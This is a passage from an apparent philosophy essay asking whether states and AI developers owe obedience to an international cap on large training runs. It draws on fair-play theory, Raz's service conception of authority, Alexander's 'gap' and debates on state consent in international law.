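- The scheme is just and benefits everyone in it.
- It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperation costs each person something, or at least limits his freedom.
- Someone who knows that the others will cooperate can still gain without doing his part.

A person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must then do his part.

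AI safety can meet the fourth condition even though one reckless developer could bring disaster on everyone, itself included, because a reckless developer usually reduces the benefit of others' restraint without eliminating it. In the earlier example of ten developers, the yearly risk of catastrophe was about 40% if all were careless and about 5.9% if only one was. The careless one therefore gets most of the possible reduction in risk without changing its own behavior.

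Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, sees no need for the second condition. He imagines a community that bans evening lawn watering to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members ignored the ban. A member who waters anyway still takes advantage of the rest. By this reasoning, a participating state could not excuse a run above the cap by showing that it added little to the total risk.

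The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult, including you, one day on which to play records and tell stories over it. For 138 days you sometimes open your window and enjoy the broadcasts, and then your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not take it, because you may have preferred to go without the broadcasts and keep your day.

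If receiving a benefit were enough to create a duty, any group could impose duties on strangers by doing them favours they hadn't asked for. Nozick also imagines people who throw books into houses and then demand payment. He suggests that the fairness principle should at least require a person's benefit to outweigh the burden of doing his share, and even then he doubts that someone who barely benefits must do as much as an enthusiast. Simmons replies that shares can be proportional to benefits, so an occasional listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half.

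### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Simmons's main reply is that the principle covers only people who accept a benefit. Suppose a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer. You have benefited without accepting anything. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

A person can also accept a benefit without consenting to the scheme that provides it. In another of Simmons's examples, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it, refuses to contribute, and then takes water from it every night. He never agreed to the scheme, but he owes his share because he went out of his way to get the water.

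The well water is what Simmons calls a readily available benefit, which people can easily avoid. Other benefits are "open", meaning that people cannot avoid them without considerable inconvenience. For example, people can avoid the protection of police patrols only by leaving the area. Safety from an AI catastrophe is even harder to avoid, because there may be nowhere to go that lacks it. Simmons thinks that people can accept open benefits, but only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides them and think them worth what they must contribute in return.

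Simmons tests this on two tenants whose neighbours spend weekends tidying the district. Oscar likes weeds and hates the result. Willie enjoys it but would rather have an ugly neighbourhood than give up his spare time to help. Simmons thinks Willie is not a free rider, although most people would call him one. In his view, Willie is in the same position as a salesman who works in the district all day and enjoys its beauty, and nobody would order the salesman to weed the flower beds.

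Some governments may resemble Oscar, because they think a cap would only delay medicines and economic growth. A government that admits some danger but thinks the cap is not worth the sacrifice is more like Willie. On Simmons's account, neither owes restraint as a matter of fair play. He concludes that the principle of fair play binds at most a few citizens of a few actual states. By 1971, Rawls had also given up using it to explain political obligation in general.

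### Benefits that nobody can do without

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks Nozick's examples are persuasive only because broadcasts and clean streets matter so little. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have declared that they will massacre its people, so the inhabitants introduce compulsory military service. One man would rather not serve, and enough others do to keep him safe. He did not seek the army's protection, just as Nozick's listener did not seek the broadcasts, yet Klosko thinks he clearly has a duty to serve.

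For Klosko, someone who merely receives a public good must help to provide it if the scheme meets three conditions:

1. The good is presumptive, meaning that everyone in the community needs it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want.
2. It is worth what it costs.
3. The scheme shares its costs and benefits fairly.

Klosko (2013) also explains why acceptance matters less here. People cannot obtain national defence individually, but we may presume that they would accept its burdens to have it if they had to choose, because they cannot do without it.

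Survival is as good a candidate for a presumptive good as anything. But a cap on large training runs lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is worth much only if that probability was substantial. Similarly, a country without enemies can do without an army. In Klosko's example, the hostile neighbours announce their intentions, so the man who stays at home has no good reason to doubt the threat. The evidence about large training runs is much less clear. A government that denies the danger would not choose the cap given what it would have to give up, and we can presume otherwise only by replacing its beliefs with our own.

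The second condition is also hard to meet. Klosko requires that the benefits to the community as a whole obviously outweigh the burdens on it. He thinks the people of ancient Melos, much as they valued their freedom, had no duty to join a defence against an Athenian force they could not resist. "Hopeless causes require volunteers", he writes. If most of the danger came from the United States and China, and one of them refused the cap, restraint by smaller states might reduce the danger too little to justify the burden, and they would then have no duty of this kind.

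Whether the third condition is met depends on the cap's design. A uniform limit could place unequal burdens on states that have already trained large models and states that have not.

### Who decides whether the benefit is real

Klosko places the burden of proof on the scheme's members, since the outsider never asked to join. They must have strong and reasonable grounds for believing that people in the community regard, or should regard, the good as necessary for an acceptable life. He allows that someone with unusual beliefs may gain too little to owe anything, but expects such cases to be so peculiar that they confirm the presumption for everyone else. Doubt about AI catastrophe is not so peculiar, since the president of the country with the leading AI companies thinks the risks are manageable.

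In the 1987 paper, Klosko sets aside the hard problem of deciding who really benefits. If the scheme's members decide whether they have met their own burden of proof, they can rule in their own favor, like Hobbes's card player who treats his longest suit as trumps. If the holdout decides, any state can escape the duty by remaining unconvinced.

Renzo seeks a position between those of Simmons and Klosko. He argues that refusing a benefit frees someone from the duty only if they would have refused it even if a wish to free ride had not distorted their beliefs. This test is useful for governments, which may believe that racing is safe partly because they want to race. But it would be hard to apply, since someone must still judge what a government would believe without that motive. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Anna Stilz discuss when a refusal is too unreasonable to respect. This limit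 on the right to refuse applies whether or not the refuser owes anything for a benefit.

Pacifists offer a comparison from national defence. Klosko holds that a conscientious objector still has a duty to serve, though his objection may outweigh it. He usually wants to survive and agrees that the enemy is real, but thinks it wrong to kill. He can do his share by driving an ambulance, and his refusal to fight barely weakens the army.

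Another pacifist, closer to an honest holdout, might think that the army itself provokes the neighbours and that everyone would be safer without it. She would disband the army if she could, so it is hard to see what she owes the soldiers in fairness, even if she is badly wrong about the neighbours. Exempting her also does little to weaken the others' protection, whereas exempting a state with a capable developer could remove much of it. A state also has no obvious equivalent of driving an ambulance, because if it paid for safety research while exceeding the cap, it would still be adding to the danger.

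### From persons to states

The principle of fairness may fit states better than citizens. Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law*, agrees with Simmons that only those who accept benefits owe anything, but argues that many states accept the benefits of international law and therefore have a moral duty to obey it. Simmons doubted that citizens accept the benefits of government. He also doubted that a modern state is a cooperative scheme, since people tend to think they buy its services with their taxes. Both doubts are weaker for states, because governments employ diplomats and lawyers to work out what international rules are worth to them, and because there is no world government to buy services from, so they can see that the benefits come from other states' compliance.

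Lefkowitz holds that a state accepts these benefits only if it believes that it gains on balance from the legal order as a whole. The belief need not be true, and a state can hold it while objecting to particular rules, such as the ban on trade in certain narcotics.

This suggests a way to bind a reluctant state to the cap, by making it one burdensome rule in a package that the state values. Klosko argues similarly about governments that once someone owes support to a scheme that provides indispensable goods, he must also support the less important goods it adds, unless he can show that the whole scheme has become unfair or no longer worth its burdens. An advocate of the cap could argue that the UN already helps to keep the peace, so its members should accept AI safety as a further task.

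The argument does not get that far at present. Treaties bind only their parties, so a state that has not joined could exceed the cap without breaking international law. Customary law does bind newly independent states that never accepted it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* explains. But customary law grows out of the general practice of states, and states have no general practice of limiting training runs. The cap might also burden a leading AI power so heavily that the whole package was no longer worth having.

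Lefkowitz has since given a different basis for the duty. In a 2023 chapter, summarised in *Publications in Philosophy of International Law*, he argues that states must obey international law only if doing so helps them achieve justice better than following their own judgement would.

### States that start late

Suppose two leading states train models far above the cap, then adopt it and ask a third state to stay below it. The third state owes them nothing for the years when they raced, because a duty of fair play is owed for restraint, and they showed none. It may owe them something for their restraint from then on. But if the leaders keep the models they have already trained, the cap will probably burden them less, relative to what they gain from it, than it burdens the third state, and it may protect their lead.

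Simmons's proportional shares suggest how to correct this. Suppose the cap's protection is worth 12 to a leader and 3 to the latecomer, while the cap costs the leader 4 and the latecomer 2. The leader gets four times as much benefit, so it should bear 4.8 of the total cost of 6, and the latecomer 1.2. The leader could make up the difference by paying the latecomer 0.8 or giving it access to AI services worth that much.

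If the leader refuses, Klosko and Simmons disagree about what people owe. Klosko thinks people owe nothing to a scheme that shares its costs and benefits unfairly. Simmons thinks someone who willingly accepts a small, unfair share of the benefits still owes a small share of the costs, though he may have good reason to oppose the scheme. Lefkowitz adds that even a state that has joined a treaty has no duty of fair play to carry out its clearly unjust terms.

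### Before any scheme exists

Hart gives the right to demand compliance to people who have already submitted to the rules. Simmons thinks that people with no common plan and no awareness of cooperating are not in a cooperative scheme. No binding scheme for AI is in operation yet. Altman says OpenAI has slowed its own development in the past. Even if its rivals gained from this, they did not owe a similar slowdown, because OpenAI was not following a plan they shared. Fair play therefore cannot explain why states must create a binding body, since nobody owes restraint in return until others have begun to show it.

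A few willing states could start a scheme of restraint without the rest and later demand restraint from everyone who had benefited. To outsiders, these states would look like Nozick's neighbours with their public address system, unless they could show that the outsiders had accepted the benefits or that the scheme met Klosko's conditions. The founding states would also have to restrain themselves first, while their rivals raced.

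Smaller schemes could create duties sooner. Suppose several governments share reports of AI incidents with any state that asks. A state that uses the reports to protect its own systems while hiding its own incidents behaves like Jones at the well. Lefkowitz thinks a state that seeks out benefits a treaty could have withheld may owe compliance even if it does not think them worth the burden, and even if it has no legal obligation. The state here would owe reports of its own. It would owe restraint in training only if the reports came as part of a scheme that included the cap.

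A holdout could help show that it is sincere by declining such benefits. Senor (1987), in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?*, imagines Jane, an anarchist who avoids every benefit of government she can avoid without great inconvenience, so that she will owe nothing as a matter of fair play. Similarly, a state could decline to receive incident reports, though it could not avoid benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe.

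### Exploiting a scheme and rejecting it

The two-state race shows how much a fairness claim depends on acceptance. If a state that puts the danger at 1% agrees to a cap and then secretly races, it gets 9 instead of the 3.1 it expects from a mutual race, so it gains 5.9 from its rival's restraint. The rival has a strong complaint, because the state wanted that restraint, thought it worth accepting a cap in return, and took the benefit while breaking the cap.

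In the same example, the holdout puts the danger at 0.5% and slightly prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. If it races while its rival holds back, it gets 9.5 instead of the 4.05 it expects from a mutual race, a gain of 5.45. It benefits nearly as much as the free rider, mainly because it is sure to win. Hart's wording, which mentions only benefiting, would seem to bind both states. Simmons's version binds the free rider but not the holdout, because the holdout would rather have neither the cap's benefits nor its burdens than have both.

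The holdout's lead is also a by-product of the cap. Simmons thinks incidental benefits create no duty. If a scheme raises your income and you start sending your friends expensive presents, your friends owe the scheme nothing. His view is harder to accept if the holdout seeks out the advantage, for example by hiring engineers whom the restrained companies no longer need, because the holdout then starts to resemble Jones.

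If a state does exploit a scheme, fair play may also help to make enforcement against that state legitimate. Hart thought that fair play justified participants in interfering with another's freedom, and Klosko assumes, without argument, that some coercion is permissible where people have duties of fair play.

Neither argument helps much against a state that sincerely rejects the scheme. Lefkowitz considers someone who badly underestimates what a scheme does for her. If her estimate seems deeply unreasonable, others may suspect that she is lying to take advantage of them. But if she is sincere, he argues, she owes nothing in fairness, because she would be content to let the scheme collapse. He thinks she still acts wrongly if her failure to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights, but that duty comes from those rights, and she would have it even if she had never benefited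 from the scheme.

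## Authority that helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do

A state that wants nothing from a cap on training runs still has a reason not to endanger other people. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built his theory of authority on reasons like this one, which apply to people regardless of what they care about. He held that one party can have authority over another if obedience makes the second party better at doing what it already ought to do. He called this the service conception because the authority serves its subjects. It has a better chance than the fair-play argument of justifying authority over a state that refuses to join because it sincerely doesn't want the cap's benefits.

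Raz was partly answering Robert Paul Wolff, an American philosopher who argued in 1970 that no government has authority. Wolff thought that people have a duty to act on their own moral judgement, and that anyone who does something merely because an official says so neglects that duty. Raz replied that people who insist on using their own judgement may act worse than if they had obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, by the legal philosopher Leslie Green, adds that promises and contracts also require people to set their judgement aside, and that an anarchist society would need plenty of both.

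### The service conception step by step

According to Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. Citizens have a reason to give a fair share of their resources to the common good, for example, and a good tax law specifies how much they should pay and to whom. An international body would meet this standard if it set a cap on AI training runs according to the dangers and benefits of large runs. It would fail if it set the cap to protect two companies' market share, since other states have no reason to protect those companies.

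According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the authority's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by acting on those reasons directly (Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, 2004). These reasons need not be selfish. Green writes that if it is wrong to invest in countries that tolerate slavery, a financial consultant deserves deference only if the advice steers clients away from those countries, however much money they could make there.

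According to the pre-emption thesis, an authoritative directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons. In Raz's example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision should already reflect the arguments on both sides, so a party who weighed the decision against those arguments would count them twice. Similarly, if the body considered the medicines that a large run might produce when setting its cap, a developer cannot cite them again as a reason to exceed it. Pre-emption can be limited in scope. An employee may have to follow a manager's instruction even when another method is more efficient, but perhaps not when the job is dangerous.

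Raz also thought that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. A team of government psychologists might pick better friends for someone than he would, but he has no duty to accept their choices. Raz called this the independence condition. A reluctant government would probably appeal to it, and could say that its people are entitled to decide how much risk to take for faster growth. That would be a good reply if the danger stopped at the border, but an AI catastrophe could also kill people in other countries who had no part in the decision.

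### Knowing more and coordinating

A body could pass Raz's test by knowing more than its subjects, as a doctor knows more than a patient. It could also pass by getting many parties to follow the same rule, even if it knew no more than they did. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major, perhaps the main, source of legitimate political authority.

Suppose governments want to know about every very large training run, but one country requires developers to report runs above 10²⁵ operations and another only those above 10²⁶. A developer can then do a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the second country without reporting it. Any threshold in that range might work if all the governments used it. A government whose experts prefer 3 × 10²⁵ would do better to join the others at 10²⁶ than to keep its own threshold alone. Once the others are ready to follow an international body's choice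 of threshold, that choice gives the government a new reason to adopt it, even if the body picked the number at random.

An order to halt a particular run needs a different justification. Halting a safe run only destroys its benefits, even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous. The body therefore has to judge the danger better than the developer or its government would. This may be hard, because the developer sees the test results first and knows how it built the model. Green makes a similar point about fisheries and global warming. An official may know better than most people what to do, but some scientists will know as much or more, and in some areas there is no agreed way to tell who is an expert.

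However, the body does not have to contain the best experts. In the earlier example of five developers with independent errors, a body that only counted their votes would be wrong about a harmful release less than a tenth as often as any one of them. It might also be less biased, because a developer that has spent a lot of money preparing a run has a motive to judge it safe. Raz cites ignorance, bias and weak resolve as reasons to leave a judgement to someone else.

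The subjects of any directive must be able to tell what it requires without reopening the dispute it was meant to settle. Otherwise, Raz thought, they could not benefit from it. A rule against "dangerous" training runs would not meet this requirement, because each developer would have to judge how dangerous its run was to know whether the rule applied. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is a crude measure of danger, but people who disagree completely about the danger can agree on whether a run has exceeded it.

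### Whether cooperation needs obedience

Green has long doubted that the need to coordinate can support a duty to obey. *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (Green 1983) challenged the attempt to base the authority of law on that need, and his later work extended the argument to other problems of cooperation.

To solve a pure coordination problem, states need only a salient rule, such as a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it doesn't matter whether the rule came from an international body or a newspaper. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, but a state that complies to avoid a penalty is acting out of self-interest rather than obedience. If information solves the first problem and incentives solve the second, a duty to obey seems unnecessary.

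Raz's test also gives an awkward result in a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example of two racing states, with the danger at 1%, a state gets 6 if both keep to the cap and 9 if only that state breaks it. A state that had reason to care only about its own people would follow that reason better by cheating, so the body would have no authority over it.

Now suppose that the state ought to count both populations equally. If its rival restrains, cheating is worth 9 to its own people and −0.9 to the rival's, a total of 8.1, while restraint is worth a total of 12. If the rival races, restraint still has the higher total, 8.1 to 6.2. The state then has good reason to restrain before any body orders it to, and an order adds something only if the state would otherwise misjudge or ignore that reason.

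Governments would often misjudge whether they have good enough reason to join a common scheme, and Raz's reply to Green depends on this. The question can be hard, and an institution may judge it better than its members. The choice between schemes is also seldom neutral, and two governments that each insist on their own method of counting operations could both gain by treating a third party's decision as final. Green could answer that once each expects the other to accept the decision, it is just another salient rule. That answer seems right for an ordinary reporting standard, but it is less convincing where the parties do not yet agree that they need a standard at all.

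Penalties alone may also be too weak to deter racing. In the simplest prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty of 3 was enough if it was certain to be imposed. If the body detected only 60% of violations, the expected penalty would be 1.8, and racing against a restrained rival would bring 3.2, compared with 3 for restraint. A government that believed it had a duty to obey might comply anyway. That would make the belief useful, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

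Green reports another argument, that a legal system must be able to enforce its rules before people have a duty to obey them. If it cannot stop people from cheating, it would be unjust to demand obedience from those the cheats will exploit. Authority based on coordination has a similar limit, since a state cannot coordinate with others by adopting a threshold that nobody else uses. A new AI body would therefore have little authority of this kind until states began to follow its rules, however good those rules were.

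### Good advice and the right to command

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall accepts that obeying can make people act better but denies that this gives anyone a right to command them. Suppose a client would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions than by investing on her own. She may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but he has no standing to demand that she comply or to hold her to account if she doesn't. An agency of excellent AI engineers might be in the same position, in which case a developer that ignored its warnings could be reckless without being accountable to the agency.

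Raz can resist the example in two ways. The client may decide that she has better things to do than get rich, so the adviser's instructions apply only if she wants the money. Running her own finances may also matter more than running them well. Neither reply would justify a developer in ignoring the agency, because avoiding a catastrophe is not an optional goal and the danger extends to other people.

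In his other, more general reply, Raz distinguishes the power to impose duties from the right to rule. On his account, a duty is a reason that applies to someone whatever he wants and replaces some of his other reasons, and he need not owe it to anyone in particular. If he is right, a developer could have a duty to stop when the agency told it to. But this is less than advocates of a binding body want, because the agency would have no right to the developer's obedience and would need a further justification for fining it.

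Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, also objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. If believing that you will recover from an illness would cheer you up, that is a reason to want the belief, but not evidence that it is true. Likewise, the benefits of treating a body as an authority do not make it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a subject that really would act better by following directives and setting its other reasons aside has a duty in Raz's sense, not merely a reason to behave as if it had one.

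A case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams is harder for Raz to answer. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George knows he would be worse at the job than any other candidate, so he can best slow production by accepting it and doing as they say. He acts better by following their orders, but it would be perverse to conclude that they have authority over him.

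One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. Nathan Adams adds that a body has standing to give orders only if it is trustworthy enough and recognises the responsibility that comes with changing other people's reasons. Both conditions make Raz's theory more believable but its requirements harder to meet. Suppose the leading AI powers set up a body to keep everyone else behind, but a poorer state would still reduce the danger by following the body's rules. The state would have a reason to comply, even though the body had no authority over it.

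### Alexander's gap

Even a trustworthy body has to govern with general rules, and general rules are sometimes wrong. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, argues that it can be rational to demand that people always obey a rule, even though obeying it is sometimes irrational for them. On his account, people make mistakes when they apply a principle case by case, so they may do better under a blunt rule that is easy to follow and monitor, even though it will forbid some actions that ought to go ahead.

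Suppose developers propose 100 runs above the cap. Twenty are safe and would each do 10 units of good, while the other eighty would each do 20 units of harm. Suppose also that developers may go ahead whenever they judge a run safe, and that they approve 90% of the safe runs and 20% of the harmful ones. Then 18 safe and 16 harmful runs take place, doing 180 units of good and 320 of harm. A cap without exceptions is better because it avoids this net loss of 140 units, but it also blocks the twenty safe runs. A developer with one of those runs therefore has a reason to break the cap, even though the body has a reason to enforce it.

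Alexander considers several ways to close the gap and thinks they all fail:

- The rule could say "obey unless the reasons against obeying are stronger". But then it would give almost no guidance, and its subjects would be back to judging each case for themselves.
- Officials could punish only the violations that they think were mistaken, as the legal theorist Frederick Schauer proposed. But too many people who wrongly thought they were justified would then break the rule, and officials would find it hard to punish those who had acted in good faith.
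- The rule could have a fixed weight, so that only strong reasons justified breaking it, which was another of Schauer's ideas. But some violations would be right on balance by less than that weight, and the rule would still forbid them.

Alexander does not think a promise to obey would help either. He describes one view on which a promise creates a new moral reason only if the promised act was previously morally indifferent, leaving aside the effects on people who relied on the promise. On this view, no number of promises could oblige someone to steal a dime. If this view is right, a state that had signed a treaty could still have most reason to break the cap in a particular case. Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and “the Gap”*, offers grounds for thinking that the gap might yet be closed.

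Raz can narrow it by pointing out that a developer does not know whether its run is one of the twenty. It knows only that it has judged the run safe, and in the example 16 of the 34 runs developers approve are harmful. Going ahead would therefore do about 4 units of harm on average, so the developer should obey even when it thinks the cap is mistaken. Raz would allow it to disobey when the mistake is clear, as it might be if the body had misread the size of a run. The developer can look for clear mistakes without reconsidering the whole question every time.

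This reply works only for developers with ordinary judgement. Suppose one developer approves 1% of harmful runs and 90% of safe ones. About 96% of the runs it approves are safe, and its approved runs do nearly 9 units of good each on average. By Raz's test, the cap has no authority over this developer. But every developer would like to claim such judgement, and if the body cannot tell which claims are true, it has good reason to enforce the cap against all of them. The body might then have legitimacy with respect to the best developer without having authority over it.

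### What follows for those who disagree

Under the service conception, a subject's duty to obey depends on whether it would in fact act better by obeying, and the subject can be wrong about this. A government that refuses in good faith to accept an international body's rules can therefore still have a duty to obey them if the body's judgement is better than its own. But if the body consistently exaggerates the danger, even a government that shares its fears has no duty to defer to it about how serious the danger is.

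This would be very hard on dissenters if they could not find out whose judgement was better. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz modified his account, defended it against critics, and required that subjects be able to know that a body meets the conditions for authority, though they need not actually know it. A government that refuses to look at the body's record cannot plead ignorance, but a body would have no authority if nobody could reasonably discover that its judgement was better.

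A body that orders training runs to stop will find it difficult to show that its judgement is good. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's daily predictions, but when a body halts a run, nobody learns whether the run would have been disastrous. The body could build a record on smaller questions, such as what new models will be able to do or which safeguards will fail, but this would be only indirect evidence of good judgement about catastrophe. Coordination is easier to verify, because a government can see whether other governments are using the common threshold.

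Raz's theory also makes authority piecemeal. It binds only those who would do better by obeying, and only on the matters where they would. The same body could therefore have different authority over two states:

| Directive | State with few AI experts | State with better AI experts than the body's |
|---|---|---|
| Use a common reporting threshold | Binds, if other states use it | Binds, if other states use it |
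| Halt a particular run | Binds, if the body judges danger better | Does not bind, unless bias or weak resolve makes the state decide worse than its experts |

This pattern is uncomfortable for advocates of a cap because the states with the most expertise are likely to be those with the most advanced developers. The body could therefore lack authority over the states whose conduct matters most. But the test compares the quality of decisions, and expertise doesn't guarantee good ones. A government may employ the best scientists and ignore them because it wants to win a race. It would then do better to obey a less expert body that did not share its motive. Whether the United States or China is in that position is a question of fact on which neither would accept the other's answer.

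### States, citizens and international law

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority*, theories of international legitimacy range from those that favour some form of global democracy to those that rely on the consent of states. Raz's test requires neither global democracy nor state consent. The legal philosophers Samantha Besson and John Tasioulas have both used it to ask when international law is binding.

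Tasioulas (2010) argues that a state's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for international law to have authority over it. A state can agree to a rule that makes it act worse, or reject one that would make it act better. He accepts that this authority will vary between states and between areas of law. Sovereignty still matters in his account, because a state's freedom to decide for itself may be worth more than a better decision. But he thinks this freedom is valuable because of what it does for people, so a government can't end the discussion just by invoking it.

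Besson argued in a 2009 article that a state's autonomy matters because of the people who live in it, so international law's authority must ultimately be justified to them, even though most of its rules are addressed to states. She gives more weight than Tasioulas does to coordination among people who reasonably disagree, and she thinks democratic procedures are the best way to achieve it.

The choice of subjects affects who would have a duty to keep to the cap. If only states are subjects, an order to halt an American training run goes to the US government, and the company has no duty under it until that government acts. If individuals and companies are subjects too, the company might have a duty to stop even though American law permitted the run. It would then face two authorities with conflicting rules, and Raz's test would apply to both.

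The choice also affects who can appeal to the independence condition. A democracy has a stronger claim to be protecting its people's right to decide than a dictatorship whose people had no say in its policy. An elected American government could reasonably say that a foreign body should not overrule its voters on how fast their economy develops. It could not say the same about the risk to everyone else, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm cannot vote in American elections.

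## Binding states and companies without their consent

Even an elected government has no obvious right to risk the lives of people abroad. But under the principle of state consent, it can usually refuse an international rule against doing so without giving a good reason. Several philosophers think some refusals should not count. They accept that consent matters, so their arguments depend on what purpose consent serves.

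### What state consent protects

A state has no life of its own to lead, and Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, derives its right to refuse to be bound from the interests of the people who live in it. Governments coerce people who cannot easily escape them, and she thinks this is especially bad when the coercion has no relation to those people's own judgements and values, which she calls alien coercion. For example, she voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American presidential election but accepted that George W. Bush should take office, because she shared a commitment to the procedure by which he won. If a foreign army had installed Bush, outsiders would have been imposing the same policies on her.

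On this view, a people should normally decide for itself how to arrange its constitution, property law and economy. An international body that overruled those decisions merely because it thought itself more efficient would be treating the people as if they needed a guardian.

Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, gives some practical reasons for requiring states' consent. States are by far the most effective institutions for holding power accountable to people, and rules imposed from outside could damage those institutions. When a democratic government has to agree to a treaty, its voters also gain some say over the terms. And since nobody knows the best way to pursue most international aims, it helps if states can decline one scheme and try another. If every country had to use the same test for dangerous AI models and the test missed something,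 no country would have results from a different test that could reveal the mistake.

Consent protects weak states too, because a powerful state cannot legislate for them, but this protection is imperfect. Christiano points out that wealthy states have more bargaining power, and he thinks agreements should be fairly negotiated as well as free of force and deceit. Poor states can form coalitions, much as workers form trade unions, or insist on open conferences, where rich states do not like to be seen exploiting them. A small country that depends on American data centres might still sign a cap on training runs to avoid offending its supplier, in which case its signature would be poor evidence that the cap was fair.

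### Exceptions in existing law

International law already binds states without their consent in some cases. Peremptory norms, such as those against genocide, slavery and torture, bind every state whatever it has signed. The norm against systematic racial discrimination bound South Africa even though its apartheid government persistently objected to it. Customary law and Security Council decisions can also bind states that never agreed to them, although some lawyers think an existing state can escape a new custom by objecting while the custom is forming. *Law Beyond the State* (Besson 2017) quotes the legal philosopher Liam Murphy, who calls the claim that states never acquire legal obligations without consenting "false (though perhaps it once was true)".

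None of these exceptions would support a cap on training runs at present. The veto still rules out the Security Council, and the lack of any general practice of restraint rules out custom. A peremptory norm is no more likely, because such norms prohibit acts that nearly every government condemns, such as genocide and slavery, and many governments are proud of their large AI models. But the exceptions show that consent is not an absolute requirement, so the case for another exception can be argued on its merits.

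The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that consent could be the foundation of international law. In *A New Philosophy for International Law* (2013), he argued that promises, and therefore treaties, create obligations only because of some more basic moral principle. He thought that the principles underlying international law could also bind states that have not signed a treaty.

That last step needs its own argument, because the reasons that make promises binding do not usually bind people who have promised nothing. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas similarly argues that a state's consent is still necessary for a treaty to bind it as a treaty. Besson (2020), in *Sovereign States and their International Institutional Order*, agrees with Dworkin that consent does not make international law legitimate. She thinks consent may still qualify that legitimacy on democratic grounds, since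 democracy exists mainly within states.

### Dworkin on repairing the system of states

Dworkin argues that because a government coerces its citizens, it owes them a standing duty to make its rule more legitimate. Part of its right to rule comes from an international system that divides the world among sovereign states, and this system has serious faults. It can leave people defenceless against their own government or a foreign invader, and it can exclude them from decisions that affect them. It also makes it hard for governments to cooperate against economic, medical or environmental disasters. Every government therefore has a duty to help repair the system.

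Governments will disagree about how to do this, so Dworkin adds a principle of salience. If a significant number of states, with a significant population between them, have agreed on a practice, other states have at least a prima facie duty to join it, which stronger reasons can override. The duty applies only if wider participation would make the joining state and the international order more legitimate.

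Suppose 120 states with five billion people adopt the cap. Under Dworkin's principle, a state that never signed would have some duty to comply if its participation would help prevent a disaster. Unlike the duty of fair play, this duty does not depend on whether the state has accepted benefits from the others' restraint.

Tasioulas objects that the principle does not specify how much improvement is enough, or how to weigh it against the self-government a state gives up. The principle may also require states to join an inferior scheme. Suppose the cap would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, while a system of inspections with fewer supporters would cut it to 1% at the same cost. Dworkin's principle seems to favour the cap because many states have already adopted it. Dworkin could reply that a mediocre scheme with 120 members may achieve more than an excellent one with ten. That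 is often true, but it is a poor reason to join if the founders chose the weaker scheme to protect their own companies.

Tasioulas also objects that the principle doesn't account for differences in responsibility. As it stands, a state whose developers created much of the danger would have the same duty to join as one that had never trained a large model.

Tasioulas's most damaging objection is to the imagined court that Dworkin uses to work out what international law requires. Dworkin asks what a court should enforce if it had jurisdiction over every state and effective means of enforcing its judgements, which he admits is a fantasy. But states often agree to things because no such court exists. Tasioulas thinks it almost certain that the United States and Britain would have rejected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights if an international court could have enforced it against them.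 Similarly, a government that endorses a declaration on AI safety has not agreed to let judges decide what its laboratories may do. If such governments count towards the 120 states, some supposed supporters of the salient practice would have refused it.

In *A new philosophy for international legal skepticism?* (2024), David Lefkowitz suspects that Dworkin's theory fails on its own terms. For Dworkin, law justifies coercion only in a system committed to treating all its subjects with equal concern and respect. If international politics is mostly states pursuing their national interests with whatever power they have, it may not contain any law in this sense. Calling a cap that emerged from such politics "law" would not by itself justify coercion.

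Salience doesn't help either until many states have adopted a practice. Dworkin did suggest a way to legislate without unanimity. A measure would need the support of most UN member states, representing most of the members' total population, and of most of the Security Council, including most of its five permanent members. China and the United States have about a fifth of the world's people and two of the five permanent seats, so the rest of the world could impose a cap on both. But under the present UN Charter, the permanent members would first have to agree to give up their vetoes.

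### Pavel on the reasons for having law

Most people accept that citizens should obey some laws they voted against. In *Law Beyond the State*, Pavel (2021) argues that the reasons for having law within a country also support international law, because both promote peace, protect individual rights, make complex cooperation possible and resolve collective action problems. In her *Response* (2021), part of a discussion of the book on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, she explains why she thinks states face a "paradox of commitment", in which they can increase their sovereign power only by accepting reciprocal limits on it. The two states in a prisoner's dilemma face this paradox, because each can obtain mutual restraint only by giving up its freedom to race.

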